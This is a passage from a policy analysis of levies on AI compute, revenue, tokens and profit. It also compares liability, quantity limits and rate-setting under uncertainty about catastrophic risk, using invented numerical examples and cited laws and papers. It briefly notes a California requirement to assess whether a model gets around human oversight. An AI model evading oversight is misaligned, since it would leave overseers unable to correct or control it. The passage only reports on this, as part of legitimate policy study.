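| Large model with strong safeguards | 10 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Large model with weak safeguards | 10 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Weather simulation | 6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Small distilled model with no safeguards | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

With f as compute and h as harm, Σfh is 126, Σf² is 237 and Σh² is 140. The best rate is 126/237, or 0.53 per unit of compute, and above 1.06 the levy is worse than no levy. At the best rate, the levy captures 126² / (237 × 140), or 48% of the possible gain. The correlation between compute and harm is only 0.08, so nearly all of this gain comes from charging sources that do harm on average, rather than from charging the worst ones more. An equal charge of 4.5 on every unit of activity would capture 58%, but the law would have to define a unit.

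The largest error is on the distilled model, which is charged 0.5 for harm of 6. The two large models use the same compute, so any schedule of charges based on compute alone, however elaborate, must charge them the same amount. The best such schedule would charge each large model 6 and every other model exactly for its harm, which limits the share to 77%. The true shares would be lower than these figures, because an ideal tax on harm would also lead developers to improve their safeguards.

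### How a fixed rate drifts

Suppose an authority sets the right rate for one developer, and the compute behind a given capability then halves every eight months while the harm stays the same. After a year at the same rate, the developer pays for 35% of its harm and the levy achieves 58% of the possible gain. After two years, those figures fall to 12.5% and 23%. To keep up, the authority would have to raise the rate eightfold in two years. At the ends of Ho and colleagues' range for the halving time, the increase would be about threefold or about 28-fold, so the authority could easily get it badly wrong.

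Raising the tax rate works only if all taxed computing becomes more efficient at the same pace. The table shows the four sources two years later in two cases. In the first, every source needs an eighth as much compute per unit as before. In the second, the AI models need an eighth as much, but the weather simulation's compute per unit stays at 6.

| | Best rate | Share at the best rate | Share at the old rate of 0.53 | Share at eight times the old rate |
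|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.53 | 48% | 48% | n/a |
| Two years on, all sources more efficient | 4.25 | 48% | 11% | 48% |
| Two years on, only AI models more efficient | 0.40 | 5% | 4% | Net loss |

In the last row, the levy falls mainly on weather forecasting. The best rate is lower, even though each operation by an AI model does eight times as much harm as before. An authority that raised the rate eightfold to match the increase in harm would cause a loss about four times as large as the gain from an ideal tax, unless the forecaster shut down first.

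Exempting the weather simulation would prevent this. The levy would capture 56% at the start and the same share two years later if the authority raised the rate eightfold. A compute levy whose rate rises with algorithmic progress therefore needs a narrow base. Albrecht doubts that a legislature could define one, since the same chip can train a language model or render a video game, and firms could relabel their computing to escape the tax. Higher rates would make this harder, because firms would save more by relabelling.

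Leading developers use efficiency gains to build more capable models, so their total compute, and their tax bills, may keep rising even as the tax rate on compute falls behind the harm. The mismatch is worst for later developers who reproduce a dangerous capability with little compute.

### Estimating the correlation

No published study appears to estimate how expected harm correlates with the compute used either to train or to run models. Epoch AI lists training compute beside a capability index for many models, and AISI measures what models can do in simulated attacks. Those data could show how closely compute tracks capability, but a capability causes harm only when somebody uses it and the safeguards fail.

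Hacking would be the most practical harm to measure first, because it causes damage often enough to count. For each model, researchers would need to know the compute in a typical unit of use, the number of attempted attacks, the fraction that safeguards stop, and the average damage from the rest. Developers have records of misuse on their own services, while insurers and victims know more about losses. No one has a central record of how open-weight models are used, so investigators would have to infer their use from the attacks themselves, and attackers may use several models at once.

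Researchers would then have to subtract the harm that would have happened without the model, and benefits such as defenders using it to find flaws. They would also need to know how much each kind of user cuts back when computing becomes more expensive, and where that activity goes. They might be able to estimate how much ordinary customers cut back from a few months of price changes at cloud companies, but probably not how much criminals do.

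Omitting open-weight models could make compute look like a better proxy than it is, because many of the cases in which people can do harm with little compute involve these models. The method would not work for rare catastrophes because there are too few past cases.

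## Do revenue and tokens track the expected harm from AI?

Developers already count revenue and tokens to bill their customers, so both are easier to observe than misuse. A levy on AI revenue charges a fixed percentage of what customers pay, which taxes each unit of activity in proportion to its price. A uniform rate is therefore right only if every dollar of sales comes with the same harm.

### Harm with and without sales

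Some harms plausibly grow with sales. A company that doubles its subscribers probably gains more people who write scam messages, and one that sells more automated work probably displaces more workers. Revenue is still only a rough proxy for harm, because a customer on a flat monthly plan pays the same for ten tasks as for ten thousand. A levy on revenue therefore does not rise with that customer's use.

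Other harms can occur without a sale. California's law on frontier AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". Large developers must assess the danger from models that they use only internally, including the danger that a model gets around human oversight, and send the state a summary, normally every three months. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. A developer would pay no revenue levy on an unreleased model, even if it ran the model for months on its own research. The levy also wouldn't reward a developer for guarding the weights, because thieves wouldn't pay it on their use of a stolen copy.

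The levy also covers open-weight models only partly. A company that hosts such a model for customers has revenue to tax, but the developer may earn nothing from downloads, and people who run the model on their own machines buy only hardware and electricity.

The levy affects training indirectly, by lowering the return on it. Suppose a developer expects to spend $1 billion training a model and $700 million serving it, and to sell $2 billion of access. A 3% levy would take $60 million of the $300 million profit, so the developer would still train the model. A levy above 15% would stop the project. But a levy stops the projects with the weakest sales prospects, which are not necessarily the most dangerous.

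### Care that customers pay for

A revenue levy can also discourage precautions. Suppose a developer can screen its model's output for 95 cents per unit of activity. Customers would pay $1 more for the screened version because they trust it with their files, and screening also spares other people 50 cents of harm. Without a levy, the developer screens and gains 5 cents. With a 10% levy, it keeps only 90 cents of the extra dollar, so it stops screening and society loses 55 cents per unit.

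The same applies to anything that makes a product better and more expensive. Under a revenue levy at rate s, each dollar spent on improvement has to bring in 1/(1 − s) dollars of sales to break even. A fixed charge per query doesn't have this effect, because the developer owes the same amount with or without screening.

### What counts as revenue

In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a year) was $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains why the figure was revised to about $50 billion in October. The difference came from sales through cloud companies, which keep a share of what the customer pays. If a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own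 share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI's revenue so that investors could compare the two companies.

Both methods comply with American accounting rules. On these annualised figures, a 3% levy would cost OpenAI $2.1 billion under one and $1.5 billion under the other, for the same use of the same models. Mills reports that the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product, both of which companies can rearrange by contract. A legislature could keep such contracts from changing the levy by taxing what the final customer pays, whichever company records it.

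AI revenue is harder to measure when a model is bundled with another product. A company that adds a model to its office software at no extra charge has to decide how much of the price is for AI, and a search engine that answers questions with a model may earn its money from advertisements. Officials would have to estimate the AI revenue in both cases.

### Revenue thresholds in current law

California's heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York has adopted the same test, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's original act covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that replaced these spending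 tests with the revenue threshold. The amended act takes effect in January 2027, and large developers will have to pay a fee towards the regulator's running costs.

These thresholds sort developers by resources rather than danger. California's technology department must review each year whether the definition still identifies "well-resourced" developers. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, although it acknowledged that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future. Sorting by resources is reasonable for a duty such as publishing a safety plan, which costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one.

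The same threshold would be less suitable for a corrective levy, because it would exempt a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold little, and include a conglomerate that earned most of its revenue from unrelated products. If a 3% levy applied to all revenue once a developer passed $500 million, the developer's bill would also jump from nothing to $15 million at that point. Applying the levy only to revenue above $500 million would avoid the jump.

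### Sellers with high margins

James Buchanan argued in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969) that a tax equal to the harm can make society worse off if the seller has market power, because such a seller may already sell too little even when its product does harm.

Suppose a developer with no rivals can serve a task for $2. It sells 5 million tasks a day at $7 each, and would sell a million more for each $1 off the price. Each task does $3 of harm, so its full cost is $5. The best price for society is $5, at which customers would buy 7 million tasks a day. A tax of $3 a task would cut sales to 3.5 million and leave society about $4.1 million a day worse off than with no tax. The government would have to pay the developer $4 a task to get it to sell 7 million.

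| Harm per task | Best tax if many developers compete | Best tax if one developer has no rivals |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $3 | Subsidy of $4 |
| $5 | $5 | $0 |
| $7 | $7 | $4 |

A revenue levy reduces a monopolist's output less than a fixed charge per task that collects about the same amount. To sell one more task, the developer has to lower the price of all the others, so at 5 million tasks the last one adds only $2 to revenue although its price is $7. A 10% levy collects about 70 cents a task but reduces the revenue gained from the last one by only 20 cents. It would reduce sales by about 2%, compared with 7% for a fixed charge of 70 cents a task. A revenue levy on a monopolist therefore raises money but does little to correct harm, and it does less damage than the fixed charge if the monopolist already sells too little.

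The evidence on AI developers' margins is incomplete. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That leaves 45 cents of each dollar before other costs. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a much higher margin. The figures are compatible if the higher one leaves out training. Buchanan's argument depends on the price of one more task minus the cost of serving it, which excludes training. If the margin on the last sale is 85%, a small levy that makes customers give up tasks altogether does good only if those tasks do more than 85 cents of harm per dollar of sales. At a margin of 45%, the threshold is 45 cents.

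Competition weakens the argument. When a customer switches between leading developers with similar margins, the work still gets done, and the margin goes to the other developer rather than being lost to society. Open-weight models also trail the leading models by only a few months, which limits how long anyone can charge far above cost for a given capability. The monopoly in the table is therefore an extreme case.

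Flat subscriptions and free plans have the opposite effect. An extra task costs the user nothing, so people run tasks that are worth less to them than the computing they use. The best charge on those tasks is higher than the harm they do, but a revenue levy cannot impose it because the extra tasks bring in no extra revenue. Buchanan's point is most relevant to high-margin sales that are billed by use and do modest harm. It is not a reason to be lenient on training or careless storage of weights.

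### Token taxes and their purposes

Token taxes charge for use more directly. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, urge AI researchers to study a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. At a 10% rate, the developer would owe 10 cents when a customer buys $1 of tokens. They want to protect public finances and living standards if AI replaces workers, and to let countries without their own AI companies collect tax when people there use the models. They would tax only sales to final consumers and exempt small companies.

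Enforcement would fall mainly to the cloud companies that run the models, in three stages:

- In a black-box audit, the cloud company checks the developer's reported token count against its own records, without seeing inside the model.
- If that fails, the developer pays a norm tax based on the average number of tokens that a model of its type uses per run, an idea taken from Norway.
- As a last resort, outside auditors inspect how the model generates its output.

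Irwin and colleagues describe the first two methods as unsolved problems, so for now a government would need the third, which is intrusive. A norm tax would also weaken the incentive to use fewer tokens, because it would depend on the number of runs, not their length.

In August, Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues went further by introducing the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Osmonbekov (2026) reported in September, in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, that large AI companies would pay the higher of 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliates. These rates apply when unemployment is 5% or less and increase as it rises. All the money would go to a new agency that pays for jobs in areas such as housing and child care.

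Casar said in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog that the bill taxes the higher of 3% of revenue and 2% of the tokens' value so that developers can't gain by changing the definition of a token. When a customer pays the market price for tokens, the revenue amount is always higher. The token calculation matters only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, as they might be on free or heavily discounted plans. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) refers to tokens that companies sell, whereas PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, refers to tokens processed. This difference matters for a corrective tax because a count of tokens processed could include free use and use inside the firm.

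The bill's tax rate follows unemployment, so a recession not caused by AI would raise it, but a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks would not. A company whose products replace workers would owe no more than one with the same sales whose products help workers. The provision on open-weight models tracks the harm more closely, since a company that deploys one pays if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. But an employer could attribute a hiring freeze to many other causes.

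Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, suggested charging large AI companies a fraction of a cent per unit of data they process to finance a public investment fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). His campaign said the tax would apply to large-scale corporate use and not to consumers, which is almost the reverse of what Irwin and colleagues recommend. Harm can come from businesses or individuals, so neither exemption makes sense for correcting it.

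Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* objects that slowing AI and raising money conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces use shrinks its own base. The conflict is less severe for a corrective tax, which is meant to preserve any use worth more than its full cost. Still, the starting rates in Casar's bill are low. If the best corrective rate on revenue were 20%, a 3% levy would achieve about 28% of the gain from a 20% levy.

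### Why a token is not a fixed unit

The number of tokens in a sentence depends on its language and on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for a model. Suppose a document takes 1,200 tokens with one tokenizer and 900 with another. Under a fixed charge per token, a developer that switched to the second would pay a quarter less for the same text. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that it is hard to define a token when digital data can be divided and rearranged endlessly.

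Many models also generate reasoning tokens that the customer never sees. A developer could leave some of these out of its tax return, report a different split of the same text into tokens, or secretly run a cheaper model than the one it sells. Irwin and colleagues suggest separate rates for different model families and languages. They are less worried about tokenizers, since the tax would encourage developers to use more efficient ones and save energy. As with compute, saving energy helps only if the harm comes from electricity use.

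A tax on the value of tokens avoids the problem of counting them, but it behaves like a revenue tax. If a developer halves the operations needed to produce 1,000 tokens, a compute tax on those tokens falls by half. Irwin and colleagues argue in *Position* that a token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but they propose a percentage of the price, so their tax would also fall if the developer passed the savings on to customers.

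A fixed charge per token has the opposite problem, because it grows relative to the price as token prices fall. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, estimates that token prices have recently fallen roughly 200-fold a year. At that pace, a charge that began at 2% of the price would be 400% of it a year later. The estimate probably applies to a given level of capability rather than to the newest models, but even a tenfold fall would raise the charge from 2% to 20% of the price. The charge would still be right if harm per token stayed the same.

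### Harm per token

Tokens track some harms reasonably well. A scammer who sends a million messages uses about ten times as many tokens as one who sends 100,000, and may cheat about ten times as many people. More tokens can also make a given model more dangerous, as GPT-5.3 Codex's results on hacking tasks showed.

For other harms, an authority can learn almost nothing from the number of tokens. A 1,000-token answer that supplied a missing step in making a biological weapon could do more damage than billions of tokens of debugging or translation, yet the levy per token would be the same. A levy on all tokens processed could also penalise AI-based safeguards, as a compute levy can.

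A tax on token sales does not cover training a model on 15 trillion tokens or running it inside the firm to write code for its successor, because neither involves a sale. Casar proposed in an op-ed to measure the computing power used to train and run models as well as the number of tokens, which would have covered both activities. The bill instead uses revenue as the second measure.

Customers could also switch to foreign providers if the tax applied only to American ones, as critics cited in The AI Daily Brief argue. Taxing tokens where customers use them would reduce the incentive to switch, provided foreign sellers complied. Such a tax would not cover a company that ran an open-weight model on its own servers, which Irwin and colleagues consider a core enforcement problem. They suggest monitoring advanced chips to find these companies. A token tax enforced this way would need much of the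 same enforcement system as a compute tax.

### Comparing the tax bases

Revenue and tokens can be tested on the same four invented sources as compute: a large model with strong safeguards (harm of 2 per unit), a large model with weak safeguards (10), a weather simulation (0) and a small distilled model with no safeguards (6). Suppose each unit of AI activity uses 10 tokens. Customers pay 12 per unit for the large model with strong safeguards and 8 for the one with weak safeguards. The small model is free, and its users run it themselves. The last column adds an unreleased model that a developer uses internally, with compute of 10 and harm of 10 per unit. The other assumptions are the same as before, and prices include no monopoly margin.

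| Tax base, at its best rate | Share of gain captured, four sources | Share of gain captured, with the unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| All computing in large data centres | 48% | 63% |
| All AI tokens, wherever processed | 77% | 82% |
| Tokens sold | 51% | 30% |
| Revenue | 37% | 22% |

Taxing all AI tokens works best here because the weather simulation uses none, and because the tax per token is the same for the small model as for the large ones. But an authority would have to count tokens on private machines and inside laboratories. If it can tax only the tokens that developers sell, the token tax does much worse than the compute levy once the unreleased model is included.

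The revenue levy charges the well-guarded model 6 per unit and the weakly guarded one 4, although the weakly guarded model does five times as much harm. If customers paid 12 for the weakly guarded model and 8 for the well-guarded one, the levy with four sources would capture 64% instead of 37%. How well the levy works therefore depends heavily on whether customers pay more for safety or for fewer restrictions.

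Profit is another possible base, and it performs differently on the three tests that matter most for a corrective levy.

| Tax base | Link to harm | Incentive to reduce harm per unit | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Loose, and absent for internal use and stolen models | None, and it penalises care that customers pay for | Moderate, through partner contracts and bundles |
| Tokens sold | Closer for bulk misuse, but absent for training | None | Fairly easy, through recounting and self-hosting |
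| Profit | Very loose | None, but it doesn't penalise deductible care | Fairly easy, through affiliates and accounting choices |

A tax on pure profit hardly changes what a firm does. If one plan earns $100 million and another earns $90 million, a 30% tax leaves $70 million and $63 million, so the firm still prefers the first. Likewise, the developer in the screening example would still gain from screening after a profit tax, because it could deduct the 95 cents. But a precaution that costs more than customers will pay for it would still lose money, however much harm it prevented. Actual profit taxes can also discourage investment if firms cannot deduct its full cost.

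These properties make profit a better base for funding protection than for changing conduct. Tax Foundation analysts quoted by Thomson Reuters prefer taxing AI's profits to denying data centres the usual deductions for investment. But a profits tax may be slow to raise money. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls Anthropic profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The company also reported a loss of about $80 billion, which Mowshowitz attributes to having to revalue its notes when its share price rose.

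Multinational companies can also move profits to low-tax countries by transferring software and other intangible assets to affiliates there. Even without such transfers, a developer that loses money while it trains a dangerous model owes no profit tax during that time.

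## How should a rate be set when harm is rare, very large and disputed?

An authority setting a levy's rate can start from past losses when the harm is frequent, as with fraud, but it has to work from expected harm when the catastrophe has never happened. A 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss, for example, is an expected harm of $10 billion.

### The harm from one more unit

A corrective rate should equal the expected harm added by one more unit of activity, which can be far from the average per unit. Suppose 100 units of activity a year together create the 1% risk, for an average expected harm of $100 million a unit. If the probability rises with the square of activity, the last unit adds $200 million. If it rises with the square root, the last unit adds $50 million. Two experts could therefore agree on the total risk and still recommend rates that differ by a factor of four.

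The margin is also misleading when the total risk is very high. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) measures danger as a hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month if none has happened yet. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). When H is near zero, another 0.01 of hazard adds about one percentage point. Gan's main scenario uses a 75% probability of catastrophe, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At that level, another 0.01 adds only a quarter of a point, because the catastrophe would probably happen anyway. A tax set at that margin would be low because the total risk was so high. The authority should instead base the rate on the harm at the level of activity it is aiming for, as in the banana example.

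Harm may also depend on the order in which developers act. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Sammet and Wale proposed taxing AI training by the amount of data and the number of parameters. One reader replied that a thousand motorists do a thousand times the harm of one, but that the first AI company to reach a new level of capability adds a large risk, while those that later build similar models add much less.

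Suppose the first developer adds $1 billion of expected harm and each of nine followers adds $10 million, all with the same amount of compute. If all ten respond equally to a charge, the best uniform charge is $109 million each. The leader then pays about a ninth of the harm it adds, each follower pays about 11 times the harm it adds, and the levy achieves 12% of the possible gain. The reader suggested charging only models above some fraction of the leading model's size, in proportion to the excess, but thought requiring permission for the most powerful models was more practical, since probably fewer than five companies could win the race.

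Followers still cause harm, however, if they make the leader hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories competing for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. When they compete, they take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing human experts, compared with 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. A close follower's harm should include the risk it adds by speeding up the leader, which a running total of compute cannot measure.

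### Tax or liability?

A hypothetical example shows why Shavell would use liability fully and tax only the harm that lawsuits miss. A developer's activity causes $10 of expected harm per unit, and precautions costing $2 would reduce that to $4. Victims recover their losses half the time.

| Policy | Does the developer take precautions? | Developer's cost per unit | Full cost to society per unit |
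|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of $10 | No | $10 | $10 |
| Liability | Yes | $4 | $6 |
| Liability and a tax of $2 | Yes | $6 | $6 |

Under liability, precautions cost the developer $2 and save it $3 in expected damages, so it takes them. It still pays for only half of the remaining harm, so without the $2 tax it would do too much of the activity. If victims recovered damages less than a third of the time, the developer would skip the precautions, and the tax would have to cover most of the $10.

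The example assumes identical developers. Shavell shows that when harm varies between them in ways the tax can't reflect, liability is better than a tax if the probability of a lawsuit is above some threshold. A tax is better if harm varies little. Courts could make up for missing lawsuits by doubling the damages when half of the victims sue, but this works only if the injurer can pay.

Liability usually can't make a developer bear the full expected harm of a catastrophe, because the developer can lose no more than its assets. Suppose a developer with $100 billion of assets creates a one in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected liability is at most $100 million, or 1% of the expected harm. This is less of a problem for a tax, as Shavell notes, because a firm can often afford to pay for the expected harm when it could never pay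 for the actual harm.

A $9.9 billion tax that ignored safeguards would correct the developer's total payment but would not restore its incentive to take care. A safeguard that halved the probability of harm would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $50 million in liability. One that limited the damage to $1 trillion would save it nothing. Chen and Hua, writing in the *Economic Journal*, similarly find that liability can work well for ordinary losses from AI products, but regulation can do better when research could reduce an extreme risk.

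The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, drafted a bill that would make developers of the most powerful models liable for all the catastrophic harm those models cause, even if a model acted unexpectedly. Tsalidis (2026) defends the bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, arguing that one failure could do more damage than any victim or insurer could absorb. That is a good reason to want prevention, but the developer probably couldn't pay for that much damage either.

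Friedman (2025) proposes holding AI firms collectively liable, which would increase the money available for damages and give each firm a reason to watch the others. But ten firms with $100 billion each could still pay only a tenth of a $10 trillion loss.

### When a limit beats a tax

If harm rises steeply past some level of activity, a small mistake in the tax rate can be very expensive. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, the classic paper whose title Kang's study shares, compared a fixed price with a fixed quantity when the authority is unsure of firms' costs. For a harmful activity, the expected advantage of the tax over the limit is

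σ² × (b − m) / (2b²)

where σ² is the variance of the authority's error about what one more unit is worth to firms, b is how fast that value falls as activity rises, and m is how fast the harm from one more unit rises. The limit is better when m is greater than b.

Suppose the authority expects the best level of activity to be 100 units, but each unit turns out to be worth either 10 more or 10 less to firms than it expected. If each unit is worth 1 less than the one before, a tax set to produce 100 units leads firms to choose 110 or 90, while a limit keeps them at 100.

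| Rise in harm per unit with each further unit | Loss with a fixed tax | Loss with a limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 40 |
| 4 | 160 | 10 |

In the first row, the best level is 108 or 92, and the tax comes closer to it than the quantity limit does. In the second, the best level is 102 or 98, and the tax lets activity vary far too much. Weitzman's examples of steep harm include the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. Greenhouse gases are at the other extreme, because they accumulate over decades and one year's emissions barely change the harm from the next ton. Newell and Pizer calculate in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that a price on these gases would produce several times the expected net benefit of a quantity limit.

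Two other results in Weitzman's paper bear on AI. A price works better when many independent producers have different costs, because those who can cut back cheaply cut back most. This advantage is smaller for AI because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. The case for a limit is stronger when an activity tends to be most harmful at the times it is most valuable to firms. This could easily be true of AI, since a breakthrough that makes another training run more profitable may also make it more dangerous. A fixed tax would then have less effect on developers just as training became more dangerous.

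Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that the case for limits depends on restricting the tax to a single rate. A limit is equivalent to a tax that is zero up to the limit and prohibitive above it. A tax schedule that follows expected harm is better because it lets firms use what they know about their own costs. This holds even if the authority is unsure about the harm, provided that the harm and firms' costs are unrelated. Weitzman had anticipated such schedules but thought them expensive to draw up, hard to understand and likely to be out of date by the time they were finished. Schedules are also harder to apply when the harm depends on firms' combined activity, because no firm knows its final rate until the authority has added up the total.

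Uncertainty about the threshold weakens the case for a limit. Suppose that passing a certain level of activity causes damage of 1,000. If everyone knows that the level is 100, a limit just below it prevents the damage at little cost. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120, each further unit in that range has a one in 40 chance of crossing it. Each unit then adds 25 to expected harm, which suits a flat tax. Believing that AI has a dangerous threshold somewhere is therefore not enough to justify a limit on Weitzman's grounds.

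A limit can also apply to risk itself. The AI Futures Project suggests a ceiling of, for example, 1% a month for each company. Gan's paper on risk ceilings examines a similar ceiling, combined with a maximum delay of 12 months. In its scenario, a laboratory could meet both limits by doing safety research first and then resuming development, if that research were productive enough. At the lowest productivity for which this works, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures illustrate the project's judgements and are not estimates. Enforcing the ceiling would require outside assessors to judge the hazard, which is almost as hard as setting a tax on it.

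### What economic models of AI recommend

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may prove disastrous. The technology raises growth, but if a disaster strikes, some sectors that use it can't switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster will happen, and each year without one makes it less likely. Gradual adoption is best because it leaves fewer sectors unable to switch back if a disaster strikes.

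The ideal tax on use in a given sector is

τ = μ × λ × η × (δ − γ) × Q / (ρ − g)

Here μ is the probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The damage to society is δ per unit of output, of which firms bear γ. The technology has productivity Q and growth rate g, and the discount rate is ρ.

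Their illustration sets μ at 20%, λ at 5%, η at 50%, ρ at 4% and g at 2.6%. If a disaster in a sector would lose society four times the sector's output, and firms would bear half of that loss, the sector should pay a tax of 0.005 × 2 / 0.014, or 71% of its output. The tax is high, even though the chance of disaster is about 1% in the first year, because the damage would last and grow. With these values, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the technology grows at 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because the damage grows faster too.

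A single rate for all sectors achieves the ideal only if the sectors that could do the most damage to society are also those whose firms would suffer most. Otherwise the wrong sectors adopt first, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous ones until the risk is low enough. They assume that society learns at the same speed however widely people use the technology. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) discusses a model by Joshua Gans in which faster adoption may be better if people learn about the danger by using the technology and can reverse its adoption.

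Guerreiro and colleagues instead study developers who may be more optimistic than the regulator. In their model, one developer can release a product to everyone or first test it on a limited group. Making the developer pay for actual harm works perfectly if both sides hold the same beliefs. If the developer expects a tenth of the harm that the regulator does, it expects to pay a tenth as much and releases the product too widely. A tax charged in advance avoids this, but it would have to vary with the developer's private beliefs to produce the right amount of testing, and developers would misreport those beliefs to pay less.

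The best policy in the model is for the regulator to require a test of a set size and then approve or reject the product. At its best rate, the tax still leads to the right decision about final release but the wrong size of test. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a suitably discontinuous tax or subsidy could match their testing policy. They judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so their results don't cover the case where the optimistic developer is right.

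The recommendation has changed with the assumptions. In the 2023 version, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro found that approval alone was not enough, and that mandatory testing combined with liability was best when testing was cheap. Testing is central in both versions because it produces information that neither side had.

In Gan's model of the race, laboratories speed up for two reasons. Each ignores part of the hazard it creates, and each wants to take the prize from its rivals. Averaged over the two orders of removing these causes, the contest for the prize explains 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule when racing carries a 75% risk, and 44% when it carries a 25% risk. A tax equal to the ignored hazard would therefore leave much of the race in place. It would still help in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms choose how fast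 to advance. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note that the firms can agree to slow down more easily if they take some of society's losses into account.

Gan shows that slowing development can increase total risk if the danger comes from the months people spend with existing systems rather than from each advance, because delay lengthens that exposure. In Gan's main scenario, safety research more than offsets this, and one more month of delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by about two percentage points. But nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, so it is uncertain whether delay raises or lowers the risk.

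### Could the right rate be negative?

Albrecht doubts that the right corrective rate on computing is above zero, and raises the possibility of a subsidy, because computing may benefit third parties through shared learning and later inventions. The learning could come from making chips as well as from training models. As with steam or electricity, users may also not receive the full value of helping to make the technology cheaper.

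The evidence is mostly historical analogy. Albrecht points to the rapid improvement in chips, but concedes that Nvidia may capture nearly all the gains from its own experience, in which case they are not external. Forecasts that AI will raise economic growth don't establish an external benefit either, because much of the extra output goes to people who pay for it. Justifying a subsidy requires an estimate of the part that nobody pays for.

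Those who expect serious harm can point to tests of what models can do, such as the simulated attacks on company networks, and to surveys of experts. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey whose median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe was about 10%, and double that figure to include lesser disasters. But the tests measure capability rather than damage, and the surveys record opinions. Guerreiro and colleagues note that even winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, disagree. Geoffrey Hinton warns of a threat to humanity, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton consider such fears overblown.

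Neither side has an estimate of external harm or benefit per unit of compute. Harm and benefit may also come from the same source, because when developers learn from each other's training runs, useful methods and dangerous capabilities both spread faster. If the benefits come mostly from ordinary computing and the danger mostly from the most advanced models, each side could be right about a different tax base.

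### Choosing a rate under disagreement

An authority can't wait for agreement, because having no levy means setting a rate of zero. Suppose it gives equal weight to two views, that an activity does no harm and that it does harm of 10 per unit. Suppose also that each increase of 1 in the tax reduces the activity by one unit at every rate considered. If the true harm per unit is h, the gain from a tax of t is then t × h − ½t².

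| Rate | Gain if harm is 0 | Gain if harm is 10 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 18 | 8 |
| 5 | −12.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | −50 | 50 | 0 |

The best rate is 5, the average of the two harms. The break-even rate is twice the true harm, so a rate of 5 is worse than no tax if the harm is below 2.5. The tax is a mistake by the estimate of someone who is sure the activity is harmless, but it is still the best choice for an authority that doesn't know who is right. If the optimistic view were that the activity does net good of 5 per unit, the average harm and the best rate would fall to 2.5. If the net good were more than 10, the best policy would be a subsidy.

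Rare catastrophes make this averaging unreliable. A 1% chance that harm is 1,000 per unit, with no harm otherwise, also gives a best rate of 10. That rate loses 50 in 99 cases out of 100 and gains 9,950 in the other. If the chance were 0.1%, the best rate would be 1, and a rate of 10 would lose 40 on average. An authority could hardly tell 1% from 0.1% on the available evidence, but the best rate is ten times higher at 1%.

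A low starting rate limits the loss while the authority learns more. The next table extends the equal-weight example to ten years, with the same yearly gains and no discounting. In the last two rows, the authority learns the true harm after one year and sets the rate to match.

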